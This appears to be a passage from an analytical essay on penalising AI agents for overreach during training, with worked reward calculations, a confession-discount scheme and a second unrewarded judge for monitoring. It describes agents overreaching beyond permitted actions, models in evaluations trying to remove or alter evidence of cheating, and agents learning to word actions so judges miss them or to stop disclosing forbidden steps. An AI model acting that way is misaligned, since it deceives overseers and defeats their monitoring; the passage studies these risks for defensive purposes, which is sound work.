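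As with Anthropic's blocking classifier, agents may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding overreach. Suppose four of eight rollouts on a broken task succeed by overreaching, the other four fail honestly, and the judge catches two of the overreaching rollouts. With a penalty of 2, the two caught rollouts score −1, the two missed ones score +1, and the honest failures score 0. Their advantages are −1.41, +1.41 and 0. On average, training neither encourages nor discourages overreach, but it strongly favours whatever distinguishes the rollouts that the judge missed. The difference might be luck, or the agent might have described its actions in a way that made them sound permitted.

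Agents already take account of automatic judges to some extent. OpenAI found that models in the July evaluations sometimes tried to remove or alter evidence that they had cheated to get an answer. The models wrote openly about this in their reasoning, and none of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. OpenAI found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. These were evaluations, so no penalty in them taught the models to hide anything. But a penalty in training could more easily teach hiding to a model that already thinks about how its work will look to a grader.

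If the judge penalises an agent for writing that an action is forbidden, the agent can avoid the penalty by not writing it, and developers would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Anthropic's classifier for auto mode is given only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that Claude's explanations can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Including the explanations and tool results did make the classifier worse at catching overreach. Without them, however, it sometimes can't identify where the agent got a piece of information.

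Tu and Tu calculate their reward from fixed checks instead of using model judges. This makes an agent less likely to raise its score with persuasive text, but the agent can still learn to use routes the checks don't cover.

Giving agents a smaller penalty when they admit to overreaching could help, if the penalties are set correctly. Suppose a judge catches undisclosed overreach with probability d and imposes a penalty c, while an agent that admits to overreaching receives a smaller penalty, f. Admitting it is better for the agent when f < d × c. But f must also exceed 1, or the agent could gain on an unsolvable task by overreaching and then confessing. With d at 0.9 and c at 2, setting f to 1.2 meets both conditions. If the agent becomes better at hiding and d falls to 0.5, concealment is again better for the agent than confession.

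A developer can watch for this by keeping a second judge whose verdicts never affect the reward. If the first judge flags less and less overreach while the second flags as much as before, the agents have probably learned to pass the first judge's checks. Developers can also act on overreach they detect without penalising it. OpenAI says it will set severity thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during training or fixing it before the next run. If a broken task is the cause, removing the task takes away the reward for overreach without giving agents a reason to hide it.
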